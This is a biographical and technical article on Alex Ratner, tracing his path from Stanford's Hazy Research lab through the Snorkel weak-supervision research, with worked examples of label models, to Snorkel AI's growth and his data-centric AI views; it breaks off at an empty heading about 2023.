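# Alex Ratner: from Stanford's Hazy Research lab to chief executive of Snorkel AI

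## From a physics degree to Christopher Ré's lab, up to 2015

Alex Ratner is a computer scientist who co-founded Snorkel AI and is its chief executive. The company makes data that AI developers use to train and test their models, and he told the podcast Chain of Thought in April 2026 that it works with nearly all the major AI laboratories. He is also an affiliate assistant professor of computer science at the University of Washington. He came to computer science through physics, consulting and a start-up that did not last.

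### Physics, consulting and SiftPage

Ratner earned an A.B., Harvard's bachelor's degree, in physics, and has since joked that he dreads being quizzed on it. He then worked for a while in finance and consulting, as he recalled in Ayna Insights' *Alex Ratner* (2024), a podcast interview. Clay's *Who is the CTO of Snorkel AI?* (2024), a page from a company that sells business contact data, dates his time at Harvard from 2007 to 2011, his job as an analyst at a firm called 3LP from August 2011 to November 2012, and his time at the start-up SiftPage from January 2013 to September 2014. The page gets his current job wrong in its title, so the months deserve little trust, but the years roughly fit Ratner's own recollection.

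SiftPage grew out of a fascination with patents. Ratner reckoned that the text of every patent, without the images, would fit on a thumb drive, yet hardly anyone could get at what it contained. Even identifying the companies was hard, because patents refer to IBM, for example, by many different names. Extracting the technical ideas from ordinary prose was harder still, and his attempts to do so led him, around 2013, to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

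Ratner was mostly teaching himself. According to *How Snorkel’s Obsession with Data Fuels Its Success in Enterprise AI*, a profile by Greylock, a venture capital firm that invested in Snorkel AI, he had done related work at a small consulting firm and taken some online courses in AI before he started a company alone to extract data from patents and other legal documents. He worked on it for about 18 months and called it "a good learning experience, let's put it at that." When the company wound down, he "clawed" his way back to academia, as he put it.

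Ratner entered Stanford's doctoral program in computer science in 2014. According to Greylock, he liked abstract problems and wanted the formal education in AI that he had not yet had. He may also have wanted a mentor and a sense of purpose. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Accelerating Machine Learning with Training Data Management* (2019), he wrote that he had arrived without a true mentor or the driving purpose he had always wanted in his work, and he credited his advisor with changing both.

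### Christopher Ré and DeepDive

That advisor was Christopher Ré, a faculty member at the Stanford AI Lab who had won a MacArthur fellowship and regularly started companies. Another student, Daniel Selsam, persuaded Ratner to do a rotation, or trial period, in Ré's research group, which was called Hazy Research. *Creating large training data sets quickly* (Lorica, 2017) described Ré and his collaborators as helping researchers get at "dark data", the information in text, images and charts that database queries can't reach. This was SiftPage's problem on a larger scale, which is probably why the group suited Ratner.

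Hazy Research's main system for the purpose was DeepDive. Ratner's publication list includes two papers on it, from 2016 and 2017, both subtitled "Declarative Knowledge Base Construction". A knowledge base is a database of facts, and constructing one declaratively means stating what should go into it and leaving the software to work out how. DeepDive's users supplied logical rules. For example, a geneticist might state that a sentence naming a gene and a disease is evidence of a link between them if certain verbs appear between the two names. No such rule is reliable by itself, so such systems depend on joint inference, which means computing the probabilities of many uncertain facts together so that evidence for one can affect the others.

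DeepDive became a company, Lattice Data, which Apple later bought. *Stanford Spin-Out Snorkel AI Solves a Major Data Problem* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), connects DeepDive to Ratner's later work. Both use rules from people who know a field well, and both can work with rules that are sometimes wrong. But DeepDive's users wrote rules about the model, while Ratner would ask for rules about the data a model learns from.

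### Labels, and why deep learning needed so many

A hospital with too few radiologists might want software that sorts incoming chest X-rays so that a doctor sees the abnormal ones first. In supervised learning, the developer collects old X-rays and has a radiologist label each one "normal" or "abnormal". Together, the X-rays and labels form the training data, n pairs (x, y) where x is an image and y is its label. The model is a function that takes in x and predicts y, and its behavior depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written w. Training is a search for the w that minimizes the average error over the n pairs. But the hospital cares about the error on next week's patients, whose X-rays nobody has labeled. A low error on the training data is a guide to that only if there are enough examples and they resemble the new patients' X-rays.

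An X-ray is hard to feed directly into a formula, so for many years developers relied on feature engineering. They designed by hand a short list of measurements, or features, to represent the image, such as the sharpness of edges or the strength of repeating patterns. The model then only had to learn how much weight to give each measurement. Choosing the features was the hard part, and Ratner estimated that for a task like sorting chest X-rays, it might have taken a researcher about as long as a PhD.

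Deep learning removed most of that labor. A deep network learns its own features from raw pixels, and by the late 2010s a developer could set up a standard one with a few hours of programming. Ratner's favorite example is Google's translation system. In 2016 a Google team replaced the old system with a deep network, which cut errors by an average of 60 percent and reduced the code from some 500,000 lines to about 500. But the new model learned from 36 million labeled examples for a single pair of languages. Such networks often have hundreds of millions of parameters, and estimating them all takes a great many examples.

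A classic result in the theory of machine learning gives the trade-off a rough shape:

R(ŵ) − R(w*) ≤ O(√(VC(H) · log n / n))

The left-hand side is the gap in error between the model trained on n labeled examples, ŵ, and the best model in the same family, w*. VC(H) measures how complex the family is. Feature engineering keeps the gap small by holding down VC(H) when n is small and fixed. Deep learning lets VC(H) grow very large, so the developer needs many more labeled examples. A family a hundred times as complex needs somewhat more than a hundred times as many labels for the same guarantee. Ratner cautioned that the theory may explain little about modern networks with more parameters than examples. He offered it as the intuition behind developers' rules of thumb.

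So the bottleneck moved from the engineer to the radiologist. Anyone can draw a box around a stop sign, but only a trained reader can label a chest X-ray, and the work can take months or years of that reader's time. The law may also forbid sending the images outside the hospital. If the hospital later decides that it wants three grades of urgency instead of two, someone has to label the images again.

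### Cheaper labels before Snorkel

Researchers had long looked for ways around this. Some tried to use fewer labels, for instance through active learning, in which the software selects the X-rays whose labels would improve it most and the expert labels only those. Weak supervision instead uses lower-quality labels that are much cheaper, and several forms of it existed well before Ratner took it up.

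The simplest way to label X-rays is with a rule. Most X-rays in a hospital's archive come with the report a radiologist wrote at the time, so a few lines of code can mark every X-ray whose report contains the word "pneumonia" as abnormal. The code labels the whole archive in minutes, but it mislabels every X-ray whose report says "no sign of pneumonia".

Distant supervision takes its labels from a database built for another purpose. Researchers had used it since at least 1999, mostly on text. For example, given a list of drugs and their known side effects, a program searches medical papers and labels every sentence that mentions both a drug and one of its side effects as a statement of the link between them. Many of these labels are wrong, because a sentence can mention both for other reasons, but the list is free and there are many papers to search.

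Crowdsourcing replaces the expert with many cheaper people of uncertain skill, and its theory was the most developed. The standard method for deciding whom to believe when people disagree and no expert has supplied the right answers goes back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Suppose three readers label the same 100 X-rays, half of which are abnormal, and their majority vote serves as a first guess at the truth. Reader A matches it on 95 of them, B on 90 and C on 60. Those rates become the readers' estimated accuracies in a second vote, which weights each reader by the logarithm of the odds of being right, about 2.9 for A, 2.2 for B and 0.4 for C. A now outweighs the other two together, so the guess changes on the five X-rays where A stood alone. The accuracies are then recalculated and the vote repeated until the results stop changing.

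The full method, the expectation-maximization algorithm, repeats the same loop as this sketch but uses probabilities instead of outright guesses. In the example, A ends up with a perfect score, though nobody has checked A against any confirmed diagnoses. Ratner listed two defects. The algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a local optimum, an answer that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. The update is also simple only when the model of the readers is simple. The basic version assumes that readers make mistakes independently, but two who learned from the same teacher may miss the same shadow, and the algorithm then treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

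A later approach avoids the circle by using linear algebra. Each label is entered as +1 or −1 in a table Λ, with a row for each X-ray and a column for each reader. Multiplying the table by its transpose gives, for every pair of X-rays, the number of readers who gave the two the same label minus the number who gave them different ones. If the readers err independently, then on average the largest eigenvector of the resulting matrix, the direction in which it stretches most, is either the list of true labels or that list with every sign reversed. A panel that is right 90 percent of the time produces the same pattern of agreement as one that is wrong 90 percent of the time, so choosing between the two lists requires assuming that the readers are, on the whole, better than chance.

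### The "afternoon project"

The main source for what happened next is Ratner's own account, given years later and published by Greylock, an investor in Snorkel AI. He had planned to spend his doctorate on better models and algorithms. Soon after he joined the lab, people from elsewhere at Stanford began asking for help with their data rather than for new algorithms. Genomics researchers at the medical center were struggling to prepare and label thousands of patient records. Radiologists wanted help labeling images and monitoring data to train software that would triage cases in hospitals short of staff and money.

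Ré's group had been building systems for feature engineering and large-scale inference. Users admired the systems but said they were moving to deep learning and didn't have the labels they needed. Some had already begun to assemble training data using whatever rules of thumb they had. "At first, we ignored these requests," Ratner told the venture firm Greylock. People in AI regarded labeling data as an "upstream janitorial task" to finish before the interesting work began. Ratner gave a similar account in *Snorkel’s Alex Ratner talks data-centric AI*, an interview with Madrona, another venture firm. He said there that the lab's visitors included geologists, and that its answer in 2015 was "that's not our problem".

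The two versions agree, but both come from Ratner, who as a founder has every reason to remember the problem as one that everybody else overlooked. He told Greylock that "no one else was paying attention", which cannot be literally true, since he reviews decades of work on crowd labels, distant supervision and rules in his own thesis. He also makes a more defensible claim there, that practitioners treated such methods as "tricks", left in the scripts that prepare data for a model, and that nobody had made them a proper part of building a machine-learning system. Ré gave a similar account to Stanford HAI in 2020, saying they had decided to treat the making of training data as a "first-class machine-learning problem".

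In the summer of 2015 Ré suggested that Ratner look into the requests, calling it an "afternoon project". Ratner has since fondly called this a "massive con". The work began with some mathematics on a whiteboard, then moved to a Jupyter notebook, a document for writing and running code piece by piece. The two were also using Jupyter notebooks that summer to rebuild an introductory course. The idea was that an expert would type a few rules of thumb for labeling the data into the notebook, and the software would turn them into training labels. But even an expert's rules are only somewhat accurate and contradict one another, so the software would first have to determine which ones to rely on.

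## The Snorkel project at Stanford, 2015 to 2019

The "afternoon project" became Ratner's doctorate. The notebook grew into an open-source program, first named DDLite and then Snorkel. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) set out the theory behind it. In this method, called data programming, each of the expert's rules becomes a labeling function, a short program that labels an example or abstains. A year later, *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) described the full system and reported tests on six tasks and with a group of first-time users.

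### Labeling functions

One of the 2017 tasks was to find statements in medical abstracts that a chemical causes a disease. Software first picks out every sentence that mentions both a chemical and a disease. Each such pair is an example, and its label is true if the sentence states that the chemical causes the disease and false otherwise. An expert might begin with the word "causes". In simplified form, the labeling function in the paper is:

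```
def causes(pair):
    if "causes" in words_between(pair.chemical, pair.disease):
        return True     # chemical first
    if "causes" in words_between(pair.disease, pair.chemical):
        return False    # disease first
    return None         # abstain
```

The function returns true for "magnesium causes weakness". It returns false if the disease comes first, because the causation then runs the other way. It abstains on every sentence without the word "causes", so the expert doesn't have to account for those cases. Like the "pneumonia" rule for X-rays, it gives the wrong label when a statement is negated.

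Other functions use a public database of toxic chemicals. One labels a pair true if the database lists it under "causes", and another labels it false if the database lists it under "treats". A weak model built for another purpose or a single crowd worker can also serve as a labeling function, so the older forms of weak supervision can all be expressed this way. The team wrote 33 functions for this task and ran them on 8,272 pairs. The result is a table Λ with a row for each pair, a column for each function, and a vote or a blank in every cell.

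In earlier systems, Ratner's group and its collaborators had settled conflicts by putting their rules in a fixed order and taking the first answer. Getting the order right often took an expert weeks or more.

### Finding the accuracies without the answers

Suppose that three functions vote on a pair. They are right 90, 60 and 60 percent of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and true and false pairs are equally common. The first votes true and the other two vote false, so a majority vote says false. But the first vote multiplies the odds of true by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while each of the others divides them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5:

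9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean the pair is true with probability 0.8. Over many pairs, the majority of these three functions would be right about 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the first function alone. Weighting the votes brings accuracy back to 90 percent.

This calculation requires the accuracies, which can be estimated from the agreement between the functions alone, as with crowd workers. If each vote is written as +1 for true or −1 for false, the product of two functions' votes on the same pair is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. In the example, the average product computed from the table is 0.16 for the first and second functions, 0.16 for the first and third, and 0.04 for the second and third.

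Now let a be the average product of a function's vote and the true label. It equals twice the accuracy minus one, so a function that is right 90 percent of the time has a = 0.8. If two functions err independently, the average product of their votes is simply the product of their a's, because the true label multiplied by itself is always 1 and drops out. That leaves three equations with three unknowns, and for the first function the solution is:

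a₁ = √(0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04) = 0.8

So its accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 percent. The same steps give 60 percent for the other two.

The square root could also be negative, so this method, like the older one from linear algebra, has to assume that the functions are, on average, better than chance. It also needs plenty of data. With 100 pairs, random variation typically shifts each average by about 0.1, which is more than the 0.04 being measured. With 10,000 pairs, the shift is about 0.01, and that uncertainty in the 0.04 alone still leaves the first function's accuracy anywhere from about 86 to 96 percent. But the pairs need no labels, so more of them are easy to collect.

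The shortcut comes from later work in Ré's lab. In *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), Fu, Chen and colleagues used it to estimate accuracies 170 times faster on average than the previous approach, and credited similar ideas to researchers outside the lab. The 2017 system instead fitted a generative model, called the label model, which gives the probability of any given table of votes. In the basic version, each function has one probability of voting at all and another of being right when it does. The software adds up the probability of the observed votes over every possible set of true labels, then adjusts those two probabilities for each function to make the observed votes as probable as possible. If the functions are independent, the label model amounts to the old model of crowd workers.

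The assumption that functions err independently can fail, because experts often write several variations on one rule. In an extreme case that Ratner and colleagues described in 2017, five functions are each right 99 percent of the time and err independently, while five others always vote alike and are right half the time. A model that assumes all ten are independent fits best when it rates the five identical functions as 100 percent accurate and the five good ones as 50 percent accurate. Snorkel therefore looked for pairs of functions that agreed suspiciously often and added a term to the model for each pair. Including every possible pair among 100 functions took about 45 minutes on 10,000 examples, but a faster method could pick out the pairs that mattered in 15 seconds.

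### The final model

The label model turns each row of votes into a probability, and these probabilities are the training labels for a final model, usually a deep network. In ordinary training, a label is simply true or false. Here a label of 0.8 counts as 80 percent of a true example and 20 percent of a false one. If the network gives the pair a probability q of being true, its penalty is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

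which is smallest at q = 0.8. Labels the functions are unsure about therefore pull the network less strongly in either direction.

The network is worth training because the functions abstain so often. One sentence in the medical abstracts reported myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". All 33 functions abstained on it, yet the network correctly marked it as true. It had presumably learned other wording that tends to appear in sentences the functions did label. A final model can also use a different kind of data from the functions. For chest X-rays, the team wrote 18 functions that applied to the radiologists' reports, then used the resulting labels to train a network on the images alone.

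The 2016 paper also proves that, with a fixed number of labeling functions, the final model's error shrinks as unlabeled examples are added, at the same rate as it would with hand-labeled ones. But the proof assumes that once the votes on an example are known, its other features give no further information about the true label. Taken literally, this rules out the magnesium case, where there were no votes and the wording gave the answer. The theorem therefore explains why more unlabeled data helps, but not how the network can label examples that received no votes, which is the most useful thing it does.

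### What the 2017 tests found

For text, the main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision (the share of reported links that are real) with recall (the share of real links that the model finds). For X-rays, it was AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one, where guessing would score about 50.

| Task | Earlier heuristics | Snorkel | Hand labels |
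|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in abstracts (F1) | 17.6 | 54.1 | – |
| Pain levels in clinical notes (F1) | 72.2 | 81.4 | – |
| Chemicals causing diseases (F1) | 29.4 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in news articles (F1) | 15.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (AUC) | – | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Mood of tweets about the weather (% right) | – | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Ratner and colleagues reported an average gain of 132 percent over earlier heuristics, mostly distant supervision. Scores more than tripled on chemical reactions and married couples, where the old method had barely worked, but rose by only 13 percent on the clinical notes. On the four tasks with hand labels to compare, Snorkel fell short by an average of 3.60 percent. The tweet task had only a few hundred hand-labeled examples, though Ratner and colleagues described the hand-labeled sets as large. Its test set had 64 tweets,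 so the gap between Snorkel's 65.6 percent and the 68.8 percent from hand labels was only two tweets. The result for chemicals and diseases is more convincing because the test set had 4,620 examples and Snorkel came within two points of labels made by experts.

The team also ran a user study at a two-day workshop with 15 biomedical researchers, all of whom could program in Python. The researchers spent one seven-hour day learning Snorkel, including two and a half hours writing functions to find married couples in the news. For comparison, the team trained models on about 2,520 labels from crowd workers, which is seven hours' worth at about 10 seconds per label. The researchers' models averaged an F1 of 30.4, 45.5 percent higher than the 20.9 for models trained on hand labels. Eight of the 14 researchers who wrote functions matched or beat hand labeling.

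According to the paper, the researchers also built their models 2.8 times faster. That figure is seven hours divided by two and a half, which leaves out the time they spent learning the system. A newcomer would have spent the whole day either way, ending up with a better model by using Snorkel but saving no time until the second project.

### When a majority vote is enough

Fitting a label model takes time and often changes little. Weighting the votes helps most when a few functions vote on each example and disagree. If most examples get only one vote, there is nothing to weigh, and if every example gets a great many votes from functions that are better than chance on average, the majority is nearly always right. In the 2017 tests, weighting corrected a net 7 percent of the labels for the X-rays, which had an average of 2.3 votes each, but only 0.1 percent for the chemical reactions, which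 had 1.2. Snorkel estimated the possible gain in advance and used a majority vote when the gain was too small. Across all six tasks, final models trained on the label model's output scored 5.81 percent better on average than those trained on an unweighted average of the votes.

### Snorkel at Google

The largest published test took place at Google. Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, including Ratner, Ré and a group of Google engineers, rebuilt the system to run on millions of examples at once. They described the work in *Snorkel DryBell* (2018) and presented it at a database conference in 2019.

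One Google team maintained more than 100 models for sorting content by topic, each with its own training data. For a new topic, a developer wrote ten labeling functions, some of which used Google's existing models, and ran them on 684,000 unlabeled examples. The resulting model did as well as one trained on about 80,000 hand-labeled examples. The team also widened a product category to include accessories and parts, so every example previously labeled as outside the category had to be relabeled or discarded. Instead of relabeling by hand, a developer wrote eight labeling functions, and the resulting model did as well as one trained on about 12,000 hand-labeled examples.

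Much of the benefit came from Google's existing internal models and databases. Many were too slow or too expensive to use on live content, but they could label training data for a cheaper model that was fast enough. Adding labeling functions based on these resources raised scores by an average of 52 percent over simple pattern rules alone. Learning each function's accuracy, rather than weighting all the functions equally, added 4.8 percent. Few organizations have Google's internal resources, so the results apply more to large companies than to a lab starting from nothing.

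The developers also used hand labels, 11,000 for the topic task and 14,000 for the product task, while writing functions and tuning the models. DryBell beat models trained directly on those labels by 17.5 percent on the topic task and 5.2 percent on the product task. The product result is hard to reconcile with the claim that 12,000 hand labels were enough to match DryBell on that task.

### How much weak supervision adds

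The main criticism of weak supervision concerns those sets of hand labels. Researchers usually set aside some clean, hand-checked labels to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked what would happen if they trained on the clean labels instead. They tested five methods on eight English text datasets from WRENCH, a weak supervision benchmark that Ratner had co-written.

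With no clean labels, the five methods did about as well as the weak labels they had learned from, or worse. With the full clean sets, training directly on them beat nearly every method on nearly every task. Training on about 10 clean examples per class was often enough to beat one of the best methods, though one task needed 400 sentences. Zhu and colleagues then tried training on the weak labels first and the clean ones afterwards. With 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences on the two tasks that involved finding names, the weak labels improved the result by less than 1 percent on six of the eight tasks. They added that labeling functions also take work from someone who knows both the subject and how to program.

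The finding depends a good deal on the models available at the time. Zhu and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model that had already been trained on about 100 billion words and needed only a few examples to adapt to a new task. Ratner's text models in 2017 had no such pretraining, and in the user study they reached an F1 of only 20.9 with about 2,520 hand labels. The paper is therefore strong evidence against assuming that the 2017 results carry over to newer models, but only weak evidence against the results themselves.

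Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, replied that the tests were too easy. They repeated the experiment on six of the older tasks and agreed with Zhu and colleagues. On four of the six, fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match weak supervision. They then built harder tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and Amazon reviews into 31 product categories. On both, more than 1,000 clean labels were not enough. On a third, finding unfair terms in online contracts, weak supervision was still ahead after all 200 available labels had been used.

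The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. A thousand labels spread over 77 types is only 13 per type, close to the 10 to 20 per class that Zhu and colleagues often found sufficient. The papers differ in the number of classes, and therefore in the total number of labels needed. Zhang and colleagues also consulted 250 clean examples while writing functions for the Amazon task but didn't count them in the comparison.

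Their stronger evidence came from improving and reusing the functions. With advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, they improved an existing set of functions for finding links between chemicals and proteins, which doubled the number of clean labels needed to match their F1 score from about 800 to 1,600. They also applied functions written for English voice commands to Chinese and Japanese commands by machine-translating those commands into English, so nobody had to write new functions. Matching the result took more than 1,000 clean labels in each language.

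Zhang and colleagues' results support labeling functions more than they support Snorkel's label model. They used a plain majority vote by default, and the best performers in their comparison were majority vote and Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. Snorkel's model was usually level or slightly behind, often by margins within the variation between runs.

Zhu and colleagues worked at Saarland University, Amazon and the University of Vienna, and their paper shows no tie to Snorkel. The researchers who replied were closer to the project. Frederic Sala had written a 2019 paper on label models with Ratner and Ré, and Jeffrey Li had written one on weak supervision with Ratner in 2023. But the team released its code and reported the results that favored its critics.

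### Office hours and the doctorate

The team in Ré's lab learned what users wanted by holding weekly office hours. They had first planned for experts to declare the type of each labeling function and which functions were related. Visitors found this too complicated, so the team dropped it and had the software look for the relations itself. According to Greylock, 50 or 60 people often came, among them more than a dozen consultants and partners from Accenture and members of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. Ré said in a 2018 talk that law enforcement was using Snorkel against human trafficking (VideoLectures, 2018). By January 2019, more than 35 major organizations were using Snorkel, according to Ratner, Hancock and Ré (2019).

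Investors also approached Ratner, offering seed money for a company and pressing him to drop out of his doctorate to start it. Ré advised him to be patient and keep listening to users' "messy, painful problems", as Ratner later put it, and he stayed for two more years.

Ratner finished his thesis in 2019. In his summary for a talk of the same title, he described the aim as letting people specify training data at a higher level, so that they could build an application in hours or days instead of months or years. He had worked toward this through both labeling and data augmentation, which makes extra training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by rotating an image in a way that leaves its label unchanged. After he finished his doctorate, the team left the lab and raised money for a company.

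## Snorkel AI's first years and the University of Washington post, 2019 to 2024

Ratner founded Snorkel AI in 2019 with Ré and three others from the lab, Paroma Varma, Braden Hancock and Henry Ehrenberg, who had helped him write the open-source software. At first they worked from Greylock's office in Menlo Park. The company had raised $15 million by July 2020, when it began to promote itself publicly.

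Sources differ on whether Ré was a founder. In August 2020 Stanford HAI named the other four as founders and described Ré as a board member. But Greylock counts five founders, and both Snorkel AI's research page and Ratner call Ré a co-founder. He was probably both a founder and a board member. Ratner ran the company and Varma became its head of research, while Ré sat on the board and kept his professorship at Stanford.

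### Snorkel Flow

The open-source Snorkel was a library for Python programmers. It turned labeling functions into training labels, but users needed other tools to find the final model's mistakes and deploy the model. Snorkel Flow, the company's product, combined these steps in one program.

In a 2023 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily, Ratner gave the example of a bank that checks its traders' messages for misconduct. To label messages faster, a compliance officer might start with a labeling function that flags any message containing "insider information", though this would also flag a message from a trader who says he has none. In Snorkel Flow the officer could build this function by clicking buttons instead of writing code. The software then retrained the model and showed where more labels would help most, by identifying groups of messages that the model misclassified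 or classified with low confidence. The officer wrote or corrected functions for those groups and repeated the process.

In *Snorkel AI*, an analysis for the research firm Contrary, Liu (2023) saw another advantage for regulated companies. Every label came from known functions, so a bank could trace a biased label to the rule behind it and remove the rule. But Liu also reported that one customer found the product strong on text but only at the "prototyping stages" for images, and that Snorkel had to hire engineers to help customers put it into use.

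### The LIBOR contract

Snorkel's first big customer was a US bank with more than 200,000 employees, when Snorkel itself had fewer than 15. When bank employees came to visit, Ratner frantically unpacked computers meant for future hires to make the office look fuller.

The bank needed help with the end of LIBOR, a benchmark based on the interest rates at which banks said they could borrow from one another. Contracts around the world used it, for instance by setting a loan's interest at LIBOR plus 2 percent. Regulators phased it out after a scandal over banks rigging it, so the bank had to find every use of LIBOR in its contracts worldwide.

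A search for the word "LIBOR" can miss clauses that call the rate by another name, defined many pages earlier. The bank also has to know what the contract provides for if the benchmark disappears. Answering such questions takes someone who can read a loan agreement, and a bank can't give confidential contracts to crowd workers, so the job suited labeling functions.

The founders and their advisors argued over whether to accept, since the work would take people away from the open-source project. They decided the chance to learn was worth the risk. For several months the team studied the bank's documents, then worked with its engineers on software that could adjust contracts to the new rate. Snorkel worked just as closely with its first few customers in each industry, and in 2022 it used what it had learned to turn Snorkel Flow into a standard product for general sale.

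Ratner told Greylock that the project brought the bank an eight-to-nine-figure return, or at least $10 million. Greylock's article also describes the benefit as "hundreds of hours" of tedious labor saved. Even 900 hours at $1,000 an hour comes to only $900,000. Either the estimate of hours is far too low or most of the return came from something else, such as avoiding legal disputes.

### Funding and customer results

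The company raised most of its early money within four months. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $35 million round in April 2021, according to Snorkel AI's *Introducing Application Studio and Announcing Our $35m Series B Funding* (2021). The investors included In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The announcement also introduced templates for common jobs, such as analyzing contracts or routing customers' questions. In August, Snorkel AI (2021) announced an $85 million round that valued the company at $1 billion, led by the venture firm Addition and the asset manager BlackRock. Vanian (2021), in *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion*, put the total raised at $135 million, and Liu gave the same figure in April 2023.

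Ratner's job changed as the company grew to 190 employees. An advisor told him that a chief executive should keep firing himself from whatever he was doing. He first stopped working on the code, because he had realized he was "blocking more than helping" there.

The company supported its pitch with customer results. The figures below all come from the company, which named only one customer, the online furniture retailer Wayfair.

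| Customer | Task | Result, according to Snorkel AI |
|---|---|---|
| Large US bank | Processing contracts | Over 99% accuracy, built in under 24 hours |
| Fortune 50 bank | Analyzing news | Built 45 times faster than the previous system, with 25% higher accuracy |
| Telecom company | Classifying network data | More than 200,000 labels improved, accuracy up 25% |
| Biotech company | Extracting data from documents | 99.1% accuracy, an estimated $10 million saved |
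| Wayfair | Labeling product images | Each round of labeling cut from four weeks to under two hours, accuracy up 7% to 22% |

These figures are hard to evaluate without the test data. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure when the target is rare. If one clause in a hundred mentions LIBOR, a program that never finds any is still 99 percent accurate. In 2020 Ratner told Stanford HAI that banks were getting up to 99.1 percent on legal documents, and a year later the company gave the same figure as the biotech firm's result. The company's 2021 announcement promised to cut months of work to days, while Greylock later wrote of cutting months to weeks.

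### The University of Washington

In August 2019 the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2019), announced that it had hired Ratner and that he would arrive in fall 2020. Stanford HAI was already calling him an assistant professor at Washington in August 2020.

Ratner probably became an affiliate in 2023 or 2024. Snorkel AI still called him an assistant professor in a conference biography, probably from 2023, but was using the affiliate title by September 2024. The change could have come earlier if the biography was out of date. The Allen School's *Affiliate Faculty* list confirms his present status and gives his employer as Snorkel AI, but it has no dates.

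The new title reflects a much looser tie to the university. Under the University of Washington's *Affiliate Titles* (2024), an affiliate professor contributes to teaching or research but usually works mainly for another employer. The post carries no tenure or vote, is normally unpaid, and lasts a year at a time, with no limit on renewals.

Ratner still supervised doctoral students. He and Ranjay Krishna, another computer scientist at the university, worked with Cheng-Yu Hsieh and jointly advised Jieyu Zhang, who began in 2020. Zhang was lead author on *WRENCH* (2021), the benchmark that critics of weak supervision later used in their tests. It gave researchers a common collection of datasets and labeling functions, so they could compare label models on the same votes.

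### Distilling Step-by-Step

Hsieh was the lead author of *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023), and Ratner and Krishna were among his eight co-authors. Hsieh was then a student researcher at Google, and his two mentors there were also co-authors, so the paper was probably as much Google's work as the university's.

The paper is about distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one that is cheaper to run. Suppose the task is to decide whether a claim follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. The text is "The museum is closed on Mondays, and Ana went on a Monday", and the claim is "Ana saw the exhibition". In ordinary distillation, the large model labels this "contradiction" and the small one learns to give the same answer. Hsieh and his colleagues also had the large model write out its reasoning, for example that Ana couldn't have got in because the museum was closed. They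 did this by showing it a few worked examples, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting.

The small model then learned two tasks. A short prefix on the input told it whether to produce the label or the explanation, and training minimized the combined error:

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

L_label is the error on the labels, L_rationale is the error on the explanations, and λ sets how much the explanations count. Once trained, the small model has to produce only the label, so the explanations add computation during training but not when the model answers.

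The large model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, and the small ones were versions of T5, an older Google model. On ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of the kind of task in the museum example, a T5 model 45 times smaller than PaLM outperformed it after training on half of the available unlabeled examples. PaLM had supplied all the labels and explanations. A small model can outperform the model that labeled its training data if it learns the general pattern and ignores some of the scattered errors in the labels, much as Snorkel's final model could improve on the labeling functions.

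In another test, a T5 model with 770 million parameters beat PaLM after training on human labels and PaLM's explanations for 80 percent of the training data. The same model trained on labels alone struggled to match PaLM even with all the data. Explanations from a smaller model, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, also improved a T5 model with 220 million parameters.

The comparison favored the small models in one respect, because they trained on many examples of a single task while PaLM had only a handful in its prompt. PaLM could also do many other tasks. The scores are for models from 2022 and 2023, but developers still train small models on the written reasoning of large ones.

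### The case for data-centric AI

Ratner believes that the main way to improve an AI system is to improve its data, rather than its model's design, a view he calls data-centric AI. When he announced the August 2021 funding, he traced this view to the start of the Snorkel project. He argued that models were becoming more powerful but also interchangeable, so the success of AI projects would depend on their training data. Labeling, cleaning and monitoring that data would then have to become a kind of programming, because doing it all by hand was too slow.

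In the 2023 interview, he described a pendulum that swings between the model and the data as the hard part of machine learning. When a technique like deep learning is new, the hard part is getting the model to work. But because models turn everything from X-rays to emails into lists of numbers, a good design soon spreads from one field to all the others, and the data becomes the hard part again. He cited a 2007 Google paper on language models, which predict the next word in a text. By his account, a crude method called "stupid backoff" beat far more refined ones because it had a hundred times as much data. The paper's milder claim was that the crude method approached the quality of the best one as the data grew.

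Ratner's main argument for labeling data with programs is that they are easier to update when things change. Fraudsters adopt a new trick as soon as a bank's model learns the old one. The bank can't fix a deep network by editing a line of code, so it has to change the network's training examples. Editing a few labeling functions is quicker than relabeling by hand. Ratner said that none of his data science projects had begun with the right specification. He also thought it "almost insulting" to have experts label 10,000 examples when they could explain what they look for.

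His best evidence was DataComp, a contest organized by students at the University of Washington and collaborators from Google, Apple and elsewhere. The organizers fixed the training code and the design of the model, a type called CLIP that matches images with captions. Contestants could change only how they selected and filtered the training data. A model trained on the best selection beat OpenAI's own version with the same amount of computing. The choice of data clearly matters a great deal, but the contest can't show whether it matters more than the design, because the design never varied.

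Large language models only partly fit his view. They learn mainly by self-supervision, predicting the next words in ordinary text, so this stage of training needs no labels. Ratner admitted that he and Ré "wrote off self-supervision as a trick". They had expected general-purpose models to come from multitask learning, in which one model trains on many tasks at once. He was right that more data would bring large gains, but hardly any of that data needed an expert to label it or write rules for it.

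### ChatGPT and the sales of 2023

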